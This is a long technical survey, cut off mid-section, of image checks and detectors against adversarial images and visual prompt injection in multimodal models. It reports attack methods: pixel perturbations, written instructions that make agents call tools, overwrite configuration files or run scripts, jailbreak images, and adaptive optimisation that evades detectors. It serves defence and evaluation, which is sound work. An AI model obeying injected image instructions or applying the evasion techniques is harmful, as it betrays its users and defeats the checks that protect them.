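# Image Integrity and Watermark Checks as Input Validation against Adversarial Images in Multimodal Models

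## What an image check inspects and what it must stop

An image check is software that inspects an image before a multimodal model processes it, then passes, flags or refuses the image. A multimodal model takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions, such as calling another program. Most of the models discussed here are vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. People use them to read receipts, forms, web pages and screenshots, and much of that material comes from strangers. The checks draw on image forensics (the search for traces of editing), watermarking, cryptography and input validation (the software security practice of refusing data that breaks stated conditions).

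*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) traces part of the weakness that these checks address to earlier image classifiers, which researchers were already fooling in 2014 with pixel changes too small to see. Multimodal models often reuse pretrained image encoders and inherit the flaw. Language models added another weakness, because they follow instructions and an image can contain them.

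### From file to tokens

When someone scans an A4 page at 130 dots per inch, saves it as a JPEG and uploads it to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the file is a compressed string of bytes, perhaps with metadata such as a date or a signed editing history. A decoder turns the bytes into a grid of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a page of developer documentation, Claude receives none of the metadata, and OpenAI states in its documentation that its models do not process metadata either. The model therefore cannot verify a signature in the file, so other software has to do that first.

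The next step is resizing. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch uses one visual token, the image counterpart of a word fragment. The scan would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, but Anthropic's standard-resolution models accept at most 1,568. The service therefore shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels and pads each side to a multiple of 28, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains. The result has about three quarters as many pixels as the scan. The same file can become different images depending on the model and the settings. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and other limits, and GPT-6 Astra receives a 2,048-pixel square as a 1,600-pixel square at the "high" detail setting but at full size at the default setting.

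The software also normalises the pixel values. Open models typically divide them by 255, subtract an average to centre them on zero, and divide by a measure of spread. The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector, and a small second network converts the vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the user's words. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes this path for Qwen3-VL, an open model. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch tokens into one, so that every merged token represents a fixed region of the image. The language model receives information about the image only through four sequences of these tokens, one at its input layer and three at early layers.

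A check can run at several points along this path. It can test the file's format, size and signature, or look for a watermark or odd statistics in the decoded pixels. It can also examine the resized pixels, the encoder's vectors, the model's answer, or the action that the model proposes. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks and defences in much the same way, into input, encoder, generator and output levels. Checks at the encoder and generator levels require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model can place its own checks only before and after it.

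The position of the check matters most around the resizing step, because a check on the full-size upload inspects a different image from the one the model receives. Developers can avoid most of this mismatch. Anthropic publishes the rule for the new dimensions, so they can shrink the image themselves, inspect the result and send exactly that. They can also set an option that makes the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. Padding, format conversion and orientation correction still take place.

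### Four threats

The first threat is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make the model produce a chosen output. Write *x* for the image and δ for the change. The attacker searches for the δ that brings the model's response to *x* + δ closest to the target, under the bound

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single value in any pixel may move by more than ε. Researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows eight of the 255 steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Green and blue have the same latitude, and every pixel in the image may use its full allowance at once. At 1/255 each value changes by −1, 0 or +1. People rarely notice: *Seeing No Evil* reports a structural similarity score, on which 1 means identical, of 0.998 at 8/255 and 0.990 at 16/255 (*Seeing No Evil* (2026) uses the larger budget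 by default).

Zhang and colleagues show that such small changes can make a model misidentify an image when the attacker has access to the model's internals. Their method adjusts δ until each visual token of, say, a dog photo resembles the token at the same position in a cat photo. They count a success only if the model names the cat, confirms that a cat is present and denies that there is a dog. On 469 image pairs, Qwen3-VL met all three conditions in 38.2% of cases at 4/255 and in 64.4% at 8/255. It met the confirmation condition far more often, in 80.6% of cases at 4/255, because it often described a scene that mixed both animals. Zhang and colleagues did not require the perturbation to survive compression or resizing, so their figures measure the model's sensitivity but give little indication of how well the attack would work on a real upload.

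Attackers without such access optimise the image on other models and rely on the effect carrying over to the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, did this with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and reached success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. At 4/255, their attack remained weak on the GPT-6 models they identified as hardest to attack. Susceptibility also varies widely between small open models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets and around 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

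The second threat needs no optimisation of pixels. An attacker writes an instruction into the picture, in plain lettering or in a colour so close to the background that a person overlooks it, and the model obeys it. This is visual prompt injection; *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the narrower term "typographic prompt injection" for the case where the carrier is text. (A perturbation can carry an instruction too.)

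Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, compared written injections with optimised perturbations on the same hard task. The user asked an ordinary question about a document image, and the attacker wanted the model to call a particular tool with exact arguments. One added line of text, refined over repeated attempts, succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three perturbation methods succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases on these models.

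This result seems to conflict with the 97% reported by Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies use different victim models and define success differently. Zhao and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether the answer carries the target image's content, so an approximate description can pass, whereas a tool call with one misspelt argument fails. Current evidence suggests that perturbations are good at changing how a commercial model interprets an image, but that written text is much better at making the model do something specific. This is a problem for image checks because many of them look for disturbed pixels, which printed text does not produce.

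The third threat is content that appears only after resizing. In an image-scaling attack, for example, a picture that looks harmless at full size contains an instruction once it is shrunk.

The fourth is tampering with a genuine image. If someone alters the total on a receipt, a model that reads the receipt correctly will report the wrong amount. An attacker can also target the evidence that an image is authentic. Redmondmag's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from a Microsoft study in which an attacker makes a small edit to a real photo with an AI tool and attaches a signed record that accurately notes AI involvement. Viewers may then conclude that the whole photo is fake.

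### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and supplies an image to get an answer that the model's safety training would normally prevent. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes tests at Florida International University in which perturbed images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2, an older research model. In one example, an altered picture of a stoplight led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

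In other cases the user is the victim. A third party plants the image in a web page, an email or a chat channel, and the user's assistant reads it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, through outside content that the model later processes. Chen and colleagues tested an indirect attack on OpenClaw, an agent program, connected to a public Discord channel. In simulation, a stranger's message with an image made the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files in 90% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and in all attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text messages alone succeeded in 0% and 32% of attempts, respectively. They then repeated the image attack on a real installation and got the agent to run a malicious script.

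An image check can do more to protect a user from someone else's attack than to stop a user who is trying to jailbreak the model. A user under attack wants the check to work and may accept strict rules, such as refusing every unsigned image. A jailbreaking user controls the camera, the editing software and possibly the signing key, and can keep uploading variants until one passes.

### Three questions about an image

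Image checks examine whether an image has changed since some reference moment, where it comes from, or whether it looks unusual compared with ordinary images. Integrity checks look for changes, though some only look for signs of alteration, which makes them closer to checks for unusual images. Where an image comes from is part of its provenance, which Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* defines as the source and history of digital content.

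A safe image can fail all three tests and a dangerous one can pass them, as a few invented cases show:

| Image | Changed since signing? | Known source? | Looks unusual? | Safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's signed invoice that includes a line of instructions to the model | No | Yes | No | No |
| A perturbed photo that the attacker signs afterwards | No | Yes, the attacker | Possibly | No |
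| A signed receipt with a total that someone edited later | Yes | No longer certain | Possibly | No |
| A holiday photo that a messaging app has recompressed | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |

Safety depends on what the image contains, what the user asked for and what the model has permission to do. An instruction on a scanned page is harmless if the user wants a transcription and the model can only reply in text, but serious if the same model can send money.

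An operator also cannot leave the judgement to the model. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on Claude to detect fake or synthetic images. When Zhao and colleagues tested their perturbed images on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images, its responses sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts but still described the attacker's content.

### Hashes, signatures and watermarks

The strictest test for change is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. If a file's hash matches the one on record, the file is the same, byte for byte. But opening a photo and saving it again as a JPEG will normally change the hash, even if no person could see a difference.

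A digital signature also links the image to a signer. The signer computes the image file's hash and transforms it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. This identifies the signer only as reliably as the verifier knows whose key it is, and it does not show whether the signer is honest.

Hashes and signatures usually travel beside the pixels, in metadata or a separate record, and disappear when a website strips the file. A watermark sits in the pixels themselves. Designers build watermarks for opposite purposes:

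- A robust watermark should remain readable after editing or compression, which suits a mark of origin.
- A fragile watermark should break when anything in the image changes. A simple version stores a secret pattern in the lowest bit of each pixel value.
- A semi-fragile watermark should survive permitted changes, such as mild compression, and break under others.

A robust watermark is poor evidence that an image is unaltered, because it is designed to survive alteration. A fragile watermark raises an alarm at every recompression. The designer of a semi-fragile watermark must decide which changes to permit, and an attacker will look for harmful changes among them.

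### What JPEG does to a small change

Compression is the permitted change that matters most in practice, and it affects perturbations and watermarks alike. A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from colour and divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 frequency coefficients. One of them gives the average level of the block, and the others give the strength of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Up to this point the encoder has discarded almost nothing within the block. It then divides each coefficient *c* by a step *q* and rounds to a whole number, and the decoder later multiplies by *q* again:

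stored value = *q* × round(*c* / *q*)

With a step of 10, a coefficient of 83 becomes 8.3, rounds to 8 and comes back as 80. If an attacker adds 1, the resulting 84 also comes back as 80, so the change disappears. If the attacker adds 3, the resulting 86 rounds up to 9 and comes back as 90, so rounding has turned a change of 3 into a difference of 10. Encoders use larger steps for fine patterns, which people see less well, and larger steps throughout at lower quality settings.

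Whether a perturbation survives JPEG compression depends on how its pixel changes combine. Altering a single pixel by 8 levels moves every coefficient in the block by less than 2, which a quantization step of 10 will usually erase. Raising all 64 pixels by 8 levels moves the average coefficient by 64, which no ordinary step will remove. Compression is therefore a rough filter against scattered noise, but Anthropic notes that heavy JPEG compression can make text in an image hard to read.

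### Measuring a check

The detection rate is the share of attack images that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it rejects. Neither means much without the other, and the false positive rate matters a lot because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its check has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. The check will catch 95 attacks and reject 19,998 harmless images, so fewer than one rejection in 200 is correct.

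The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. A check that detects 90% of attacks would cut a success rate of 47% to 4.7%, if the attacks it misses work no better than the ones it catches. An intelligent attacker will try to make this assumption false. A static attacker uses images prepared without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs images to pass it.

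Chen and colleagues found that injection attacks succeeded more often when the attacker adapted to the model's replies. A fixed set of injections that had worked before succeeded in 6% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When an attacking model could rewrite the text based on each reply, trying 32 candidates at a time for up to 50 rounds, the rate rose to 47% on both. Their attacker faced no separate image check, but a check that returns "accepted" or "rejected" to the uploader gives an attacker the same kind of feedback.

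Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute directly which pixel changes help the attack, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two, for instance when a commercial product uses a publicly available image encoder.

### How a 2026 survey sorts attacks and defences

Jain and colleagues classify attacks by their goal. Of the 65 works they characterise in detail, 20 cover attacks on the correctness of the model's output, 21 cover attacks on its safety rules, 14 cover attempts to control its behaviour and 11 cover attacks on its training, with one work counted twice. In 58 of the 65, the attack enters through images or video. Black-box attacks appear in 36 works, white-box in 16 and grey-box in 4, while 9 mix several kinds of access. The survey excludes work that has not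 been peer reviewed, so it misses much of the newest material.

Jain and colleagues use "integrity attack" for anything that corrupts the model's answer, which can be confusing because an integrity check concerns the image. A perturbation can serve any of the three goals that apply after training, depending on what the attacker optimises it for. Written instructions mostly fall under control. The edited receipt doesn't fit well under any of the goals, because the model works as intended and the document itself is deceptive.

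The survey divides defences into layers. Some methods smooth or compress the input, or train the encoder to withstand perturbations. A few offer mathematical guarantees for the encoder within a stated bound, but these do not yet extend to the whole model. Others compare the image with a specification of what the application expects, separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, detect injected commands, or restrict the tools an agent may use. Jain and colleagues judge that input preprocessing needs few resources and is easy to add, but is only partly effective against adaptive attackers and of limited use against attacks that do not depend on fragile pixel noise. Written instructions are the clearest example of such attacks.

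## Testing an image's frequency statistics: the DE-FIVE detector

*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores an image for signs of attack before a vision-language model answers questions about it. It combines two tests. One uses only the pixels and measures the balance between coarse and fine patterns. The other uses the model's image encoder to compare the image with a few known attacks. Both tests measure whether the image resembles an attack more than an ordinary picture, so they help only if attacks share recognisable traits that an attacker cannot easily remove. Neither test has an original to compare the image with or shows where the image came from.

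### Measuring coarse and fine patterns

The Fourier transform expresses an entire image as a sum of wave patterns, much as a JPEG encoder does for each small block. Every pattern has a direction and a frequency, the number of times it repeats across the image. A clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while gravel or woven cloth contains many high ones. Each pattern's magnitude *M* measures its strength. The pattern with frequency zero represents the image's average brightness.

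DE-FIVE counts a pattern as low-frequency if it repeats at most eight times across the image. It adds up the squared magnitudes of the low-frequency patterns, does the same for all the others, and divides:

*R* = high-frequency energy / low-frequency energy

The second quantity measures how widely the magnitudes spread over the frequencies. Dividing each magnitude by the sum of all magnitudes gives a share *q*, and the entropy term adds over all frequencies:

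*T* = Σ *q* ln *q*

This is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of spread, without its minus sign. The frequency score is the average of the two, *S* = (*R* + *T*) / 2.

### Checking the formula

If one frequency has the whole magnitude, its share is 1, and since ln 1 = 0, *T* is 0. If *N* frequencies have equal shares, *T* is −ln *N*, the lowest value it can take. A concentrated spectrum therefore brings *T* closer to zero and a widely spread one makes it more negative, which is the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues write.

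A toy spectrum with four frequencies, of which only the first counts as low, shows what follows:

| Magnitudes | *R* | *T* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0003 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | −0.94 | −0.44 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | −1.39 | 0.81 |

As the spectrum spreads, *R* rises and *T* falls, so the score first drops and then climbs. A threshold at −0.3 would put the most concentrated spectrum and the flattest one on the same side, with the middle one on the other. The score therefore can't be read simply as a measure of something like "too much fine detail". This undermines the explanation of why the test works, though it doesn't invalidate the measured results if the software follows the printed formula.

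The two terms also have very different ranges. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 112,896 frequencies, so *T* lies between −11.6 and 0, while *R* has no such limit. A uniform grey square scores 0 on both terms. A single white dot on black has a perfectly flat spectrum and an *R* of about 572. In ordinary photographs, magnitudes fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so *T* is near −11, *R* is well below 1, and the score is around −5.5. When the two terms are averaged, the one that varies more between images will dominate the score.

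Brightness also affects the score, because average brightness counts as low-frequency energy. A page of pure black text on white with 10% ink has an *R* of about 0.1 if a tenth of the variation in its pixels is low-frequency. Inverting the colours, as in a dark-mode screenshot, raises *R* to about 4.3 and barely changes *T*. The score rises by about 2, although the words and edges are the same.

Image size causes a similar problem. The lowest possible *T* is −11.6 at 336 by 336 pixels and −12.1 at 500 by 375, so an operator would have to set a separate threshold for each size or resize every image first. Dividing *T* by ln *N* would remove most of this effect, but the published formula doesn't include this step. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether their clean and attacked images had the same dimensions. If the dimensions differed, part of the measured separation could come from size alone.

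### Comparing masked copies with known attacks

The second test requires access to the image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. DE-FIVE makes 50 copies of the image, masks randomly chosen parts of each, and runs them through the encoder. It then averages their embeddings and subtracts the embedding of the unmasked image to measure how masking shifts the embedding. Zhong and colleagues expect this shift to differ between attacked and clean images, because an adversarial perturbation depends on many coordinated pixel changes and loses its effect when masking removes some of them.

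(The printed formula adds up the 50 embeddings without dividing by 50, although the text calls the result an average. Followed literally, it would mostly measure the masked copies themselves and hardly the shift.)

DE-FIVE computes the same shift for 32 known malicious images and averages these shifts into a reference vector. A new image's score *C* is the cosine similarity between its own shift and the reference, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The final score is

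α*S* + (1 − α)*C*

where α sets the weight of the frequency test. A high *C* means that the image resembles known attacks, so the sum makes sense only if a high *S* is suspicious as well. But Zhong and colleagues motivate the frequency test by saying that attacks weaken high frequencies, which would lower *R*.

### What the detector achieved

Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE on two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision, with two kinds of perturbed image, meta-instruction images and jailbreak images. Meta-instruction images make the model answer the user's question in a way the attacker chose, for example in another language, with a political bias or with spam added. The meta-instruction test set had 300 attacked images but only 25 harmless photographs, while the jailbreak set had 200 of each.

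They report only the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the figures for LLaVA-1.6, with the meta-instruction results averaged over five attack goals:

| Detector | Meta-instructions (AUROC, %) | Jailbreaks (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
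| Energy ratio *R* alone | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Entropy term *T* alone | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Frequency score *S* | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Embedding test, 32 examples | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Embedding test, 64 examples | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| DE-FIVE combined, 32 examples | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| VLMGuard | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Perplexity | 79.7 | 69.3 |
| MirrorCheck | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| JailGuard | 66.6 | 88.5 |
| GradSafe | 65.2 | 91.1 |

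Perplexity and GradSafe began as detectors for text prompts. MirrorCheck compares an image's embedding with that of a cleaned copy, JailGuard checks whether the model's answers agree across altered copies, and VLMGuard trains a classifier on the model's internal representations. On Phi-3-Vision, DE-FIVE led VLMGuard by about 95% to 92% on meta-instructions, but by only 96.0% to 95.7% on jailbreaks.

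The frequency test improves the combination slightly, but giving the embedding test 32 more malicious examples helps almost as much. Zhong and colleagues describe DE-FIVE as "training-free" in the sense that nobody has to train a classifier, but the operator still needs a collection of attacks. They report no test on a different kind of attack from the one used for the reference examples, so it is hard to tell how DE-FIVE would handle a new attack method.

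They also chose α after seeing the results, using 0.2 for meta-instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. In deployment, the type of attack isn't known in advance, so α can't be set separately for each. At 0.2 the jailbreak figure drops to 93.0%, below VLMGuard's, but at 0.1 the meta-instruction figure is still 95.0%, so an operator would lose little by using 0.1 for both.

The missing false positive rate is a bigger gap. With 25 harmless photographs, a single false alarm moves the rate by four percentage points, so the meta-instruction test could not have measured a rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still miss many attacks when the false positive rate is kept low. If the scores of harmless and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and about half at 1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting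 Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, report a similar result for a reduced version of their own detector, which had an AUROC of 94.7% and caught 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) separately tested some of the competing methods in *VLMShield*, using four sets of harmless prompts with LLaVA-1.5. VLMGuard wrongly rejected 3% to 5% of the prompts, MirrorCheck 8% to 11% and JailGuard 4% to 11%. Even the lowest rate is too high for a busy service where attacks are rare.

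Zhong and colleagues did not test DE-FIVE against adaptive attacks. They also did not test it against written instructions, although their example of a threat is a résumé with a hidden command to recommend the candidate for an interview. Written instructions work better than perturbations at making commercial models perform a specific action, so DE-FIVE's results cover the less pressing threat.

### Why an unusual spectrum is weak evidence

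The frequency test is based on work with image classifiers. *SpectralDefense* (2021) introduced detectors that look for attacks in the Fourier transform of an image, or of a classifier's internal feature maps. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They describe systematic, well-localised changes in the spectrum, though DE-FIVE cites them for the claim that attacks weaken high frequencies. Their pixel-based detector used far more information than DE-FIVE does, because they trained a classifier on the magnitudes at all frequencies in each colour channel.

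Even so, the detector was poor at catching small perturbations. On ImageNet photographs it missed 0.7% of attacks at a budget of 8/255, 8.7% at 4/255, 28% at 2/255 and 43.7% at 1/255. Attacks at 1/255 still fooled the unprotected classifier 99.9% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues give no false positive rates, but we can estimate them from the F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector rejected about 29% of the clean ones at 8/255 and about 55% at 1/255, which would make it little better than chance at 1/255.

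Harmless images also vary widely. Screenshots have large plain areas alongside sharp letters and thin lines, which are rich in high frequencies. Scans can contain regular patterns from printing dots or paper texture. Heavy JPEG compression removes fine detail and can leave visible edges every eight pixels, which add sharp peaks to the spectrum. Models that read documents routinely receive all of these images. DE-FIVE's harmless images all came from ImageNet, a collection of mostly everyday photographs, so its results don't measure how many receipts or web pages it would reject. An operator could measure this with little effort by running a few thousand of the service's own harmless uploads through the detector.

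The other weakness is that an attacker can change the statistic. The frequency score depends only on the image and a published formula, so anyone can compute it before uploading. An attacker can pick a cover picture that already has an inconspicuous score, or add the score to the optimisation objective to search for a perturbation that both fools the model and passes the check. Attackers already include compression in the optimisation in much the same way.

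### Perturbation detection as steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an innocent-looking file, for example by making tiny changes to pixel values, and steganalysis tries to detect the presence of such messages. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues argue that detecting adversarial perturbations is the same kind of task. In both, the attacker changes many pixels slightly and tries to go unnoticed, while the defender looks for departures from the normal relationship between neighbouring pixels. Steganalysis researchers have long assumed that their opponents know the detection methods and adapt to them, and Schöttle and colleagues think machine learning researchers should learn from this.

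They demonstrated the idea with a simple filter that predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours and marks an image as suspicious if the average prediction error is large. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the filter raised no false alarms. It caught 98.2% of attacks on an ordinary classifier at a budget of 0.15, which allows a very large change of about 38 of the 255 brightness steps, but none at 0.05. It caught only 4.7% of attacks on a classifier trained on adversarial examples, even at a budget of 0.3. These attacks changed pixels more evenly, so each pixel stayed closer to the value predicted from its neighbours.

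Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied much richer statistics to 40,000 ImageNet photographs. Their smaller feature set, SPAM, takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and records how often one difference follows another, which yields 686 numbers per image. A detector using these features classified about 97% of images correctly against a simple one-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to about 69% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. A set of 34,671 features, weighted towards the pixels an attack was most likely to alter, raised accuracy to about 93%.

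Liu and colleagues argued that attackers could not directly optimise against this detector because it was not a neural network. They left how to do so as an open question, which was answered three years later.

### The ten detectors of 2017

Earlier research had already given reasons not to trust such results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers. Three used a second neural network to spot attacks, and three looked for anomalies with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. Two applied other statistical tests, and two checked how predictions changed when the image was blurred or the network was randomly altered.

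Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first did not know a detector existed and used a strong general attack. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew the detector's design but had to train a substitute on other data, attack that, and hope the resulting images also fooled the real detector.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when tested against the strong general attack alone. One of these, a network connected to the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the strong attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless images.

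Attackers with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. For each detector, they built a new objective that reached its minimum only when the image fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most resistant detector switched parts of the network off at random and measured how much the predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner first failed against it, then succeeded 98% of the time by optimising the image over many random versions of the network at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the required change was about five times larger than usual, but people still could not see it. For several detectors, attacks on a substitute detector also worked on the real one, with success rates of up to 98%.

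A detector based on principal components separated clean and attacked MNIST digits well, because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. This difference was an artifact of how the dataset was made, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10. An unreported difference in image size could mislead an evaluation of DE-FIVE in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a detector to attack it with full knowledge of its design and to report its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. DE-FIVE's evaluation, nine years later, includes neither such an attack nor that detection rate.

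### From classifiers to multimodal models

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues made such attacks more reliable in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). An attacker who adds the detector's score to the objective has to guess how much weight to give it. With the wrong weight, the search may keep lowering a detection score that already passes while the classifier still gives the right answer. At each step, their method works on whichever goal the image has not yet met, fooling the classifier or passing the detector, and moves in a direction that disturbs the other goal as little as possible.

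Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four detectors that nobody had broken before, including one that used the SPAM features. Computing these features involves rounding, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so the attack used a smooth approximation instead. With a perturbation budget of about 2.5/255 and the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 3% or less in the original evaluation. The researchers did not attack the larger feature set, but they expected it to add only marginal protection.

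Another of the four, which resembles DE-FIVE's embedding test, flagged an image if the classifier's internal activations had a high cosine similarity to a stored signature. Its inventors had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the new method raised it to 100% under the same limit on pixel changes.

DE-FIVE looks easier to attack than the SPAM detector in one respect, because an attacker needs no smooth approximation of its frequency score. Evading the embedding test would take more work. The attacker would need the encoder, which is public for both models that Zhong and colleagues used. They could estimate the reference vector from a separate set of malicious images. The random masks add uncertainty, but the attacker could optimise over many masks at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with random versions of a network. It is unknown how large a perturbation this would require.

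Two detectors from 2026 were tested against attackers who knew about them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far built one for CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. It measures how strongly an image matches 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and so on, and how these matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these measurements to classify the image. Under standard attacks, the AUROC was mostly between 95% and nearly 100%. When the attacks took the detector into account, the average fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, both sets of small photographs. Four older methods based on distances between embeddings did worse under the same protocol, averaging 65% to 75%. The new detector still helps somewhat against informed attackers, but it is far too weak to rely on alone.

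Qi and colleagues report a much better result for their own detector, VLMShield. It combines CLIP embeddings of the user's text and image and passes them to a small network trained on about 35,500 harmless and malicious prompts. Attackers with full access optimised the text, the image or both to produce harmful output and evade detection at the same time. At most 6% of these attempts got past the detector, and many of those no longer produced anything harmful. The most successful strategy, hiding a malicious request in a hundred times as much harmless text, achieved its goal in only 3.8% of cases.

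This is evidence that a detector can make adaptive attacks harder, especially because the attacker has to preserve a harmful request while changing how the detector classifies it. But the test was not very demanding. Its optimisation attacks used the fixed weighted sum that Bryniarski and colleagues had found unreliable, with only three settings for the weight. In one setting, the attackers ignored harmful output and optimised only for evasion, yet when they changed only the image, they got past the detector in just 5% of attempts. Such a low rate against a small network with known parameters suggests that the attack was weak, and a stronger one could well give a different result.

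## Comparing answers on altered copies: the VALD detector

A model that correctly describes a photograph of a dog should give much the same description when the photograph is slightly blurred, but an adversarial perturbation may stop working under the same blur. A detector can therefore make altered copies of an upload, run the model on all of them and treat disagreement as a sign of attack. DE-FIVE uses part of this idea in its masked copies, but it also needs a collection of known attacks. A consistency test doesn't, because it can set its threshold from clean images alone.

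### Feature squeezing

The approach goes back to *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which dealt with image classifiers. Xu, Evans and Qi reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. A "squeezer" removes some of that surplus detail.

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. At 4 bits per channel, only 16 of the 256 levels remain, 17 steps apart, and every value moves to the nearest one. Red values of 120 and 124 both become 119, so if an attacker has raised 120 to 124, the change disappears. But 128 becomes 136, so a change from 120 to 128 grows from 8 to 17. Rounding in a JPEG encoder can enlarge a change in a similar way. Another squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme values. A third averages similar patches from a wider area.

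The classifier gives a probability for each class, and the detector compares these probabilities before and after squeezing:

score = ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*squeezed)‖₁

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, and it ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier is 90% sure of a cat and 10% sure of a dog, and squeezing changes this to 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded it. For ImageNet photographs the threshold was 1.21, so the detector would flag the image in this example.

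The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On clean images outside the calibration set, the false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. It did much worse against the simplest one-step attack, catching 21% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack changed pixels too much for their squeezers to undo.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) exploited this weakness with ordinary attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. They gave the attacks a larger perturbation budget or kept optimising until the classifier preferred the wrong class by a wide margin. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini–Wagner attack got past the detector 32% of the time at the margin setting Xu and colleagues had used, and 100% of the time at the highest setting. A simple iterative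 attack also reached 100% with a budget of about 18/255, close to the 16/255 that researchers commonly allow in attacks on multimodal models.

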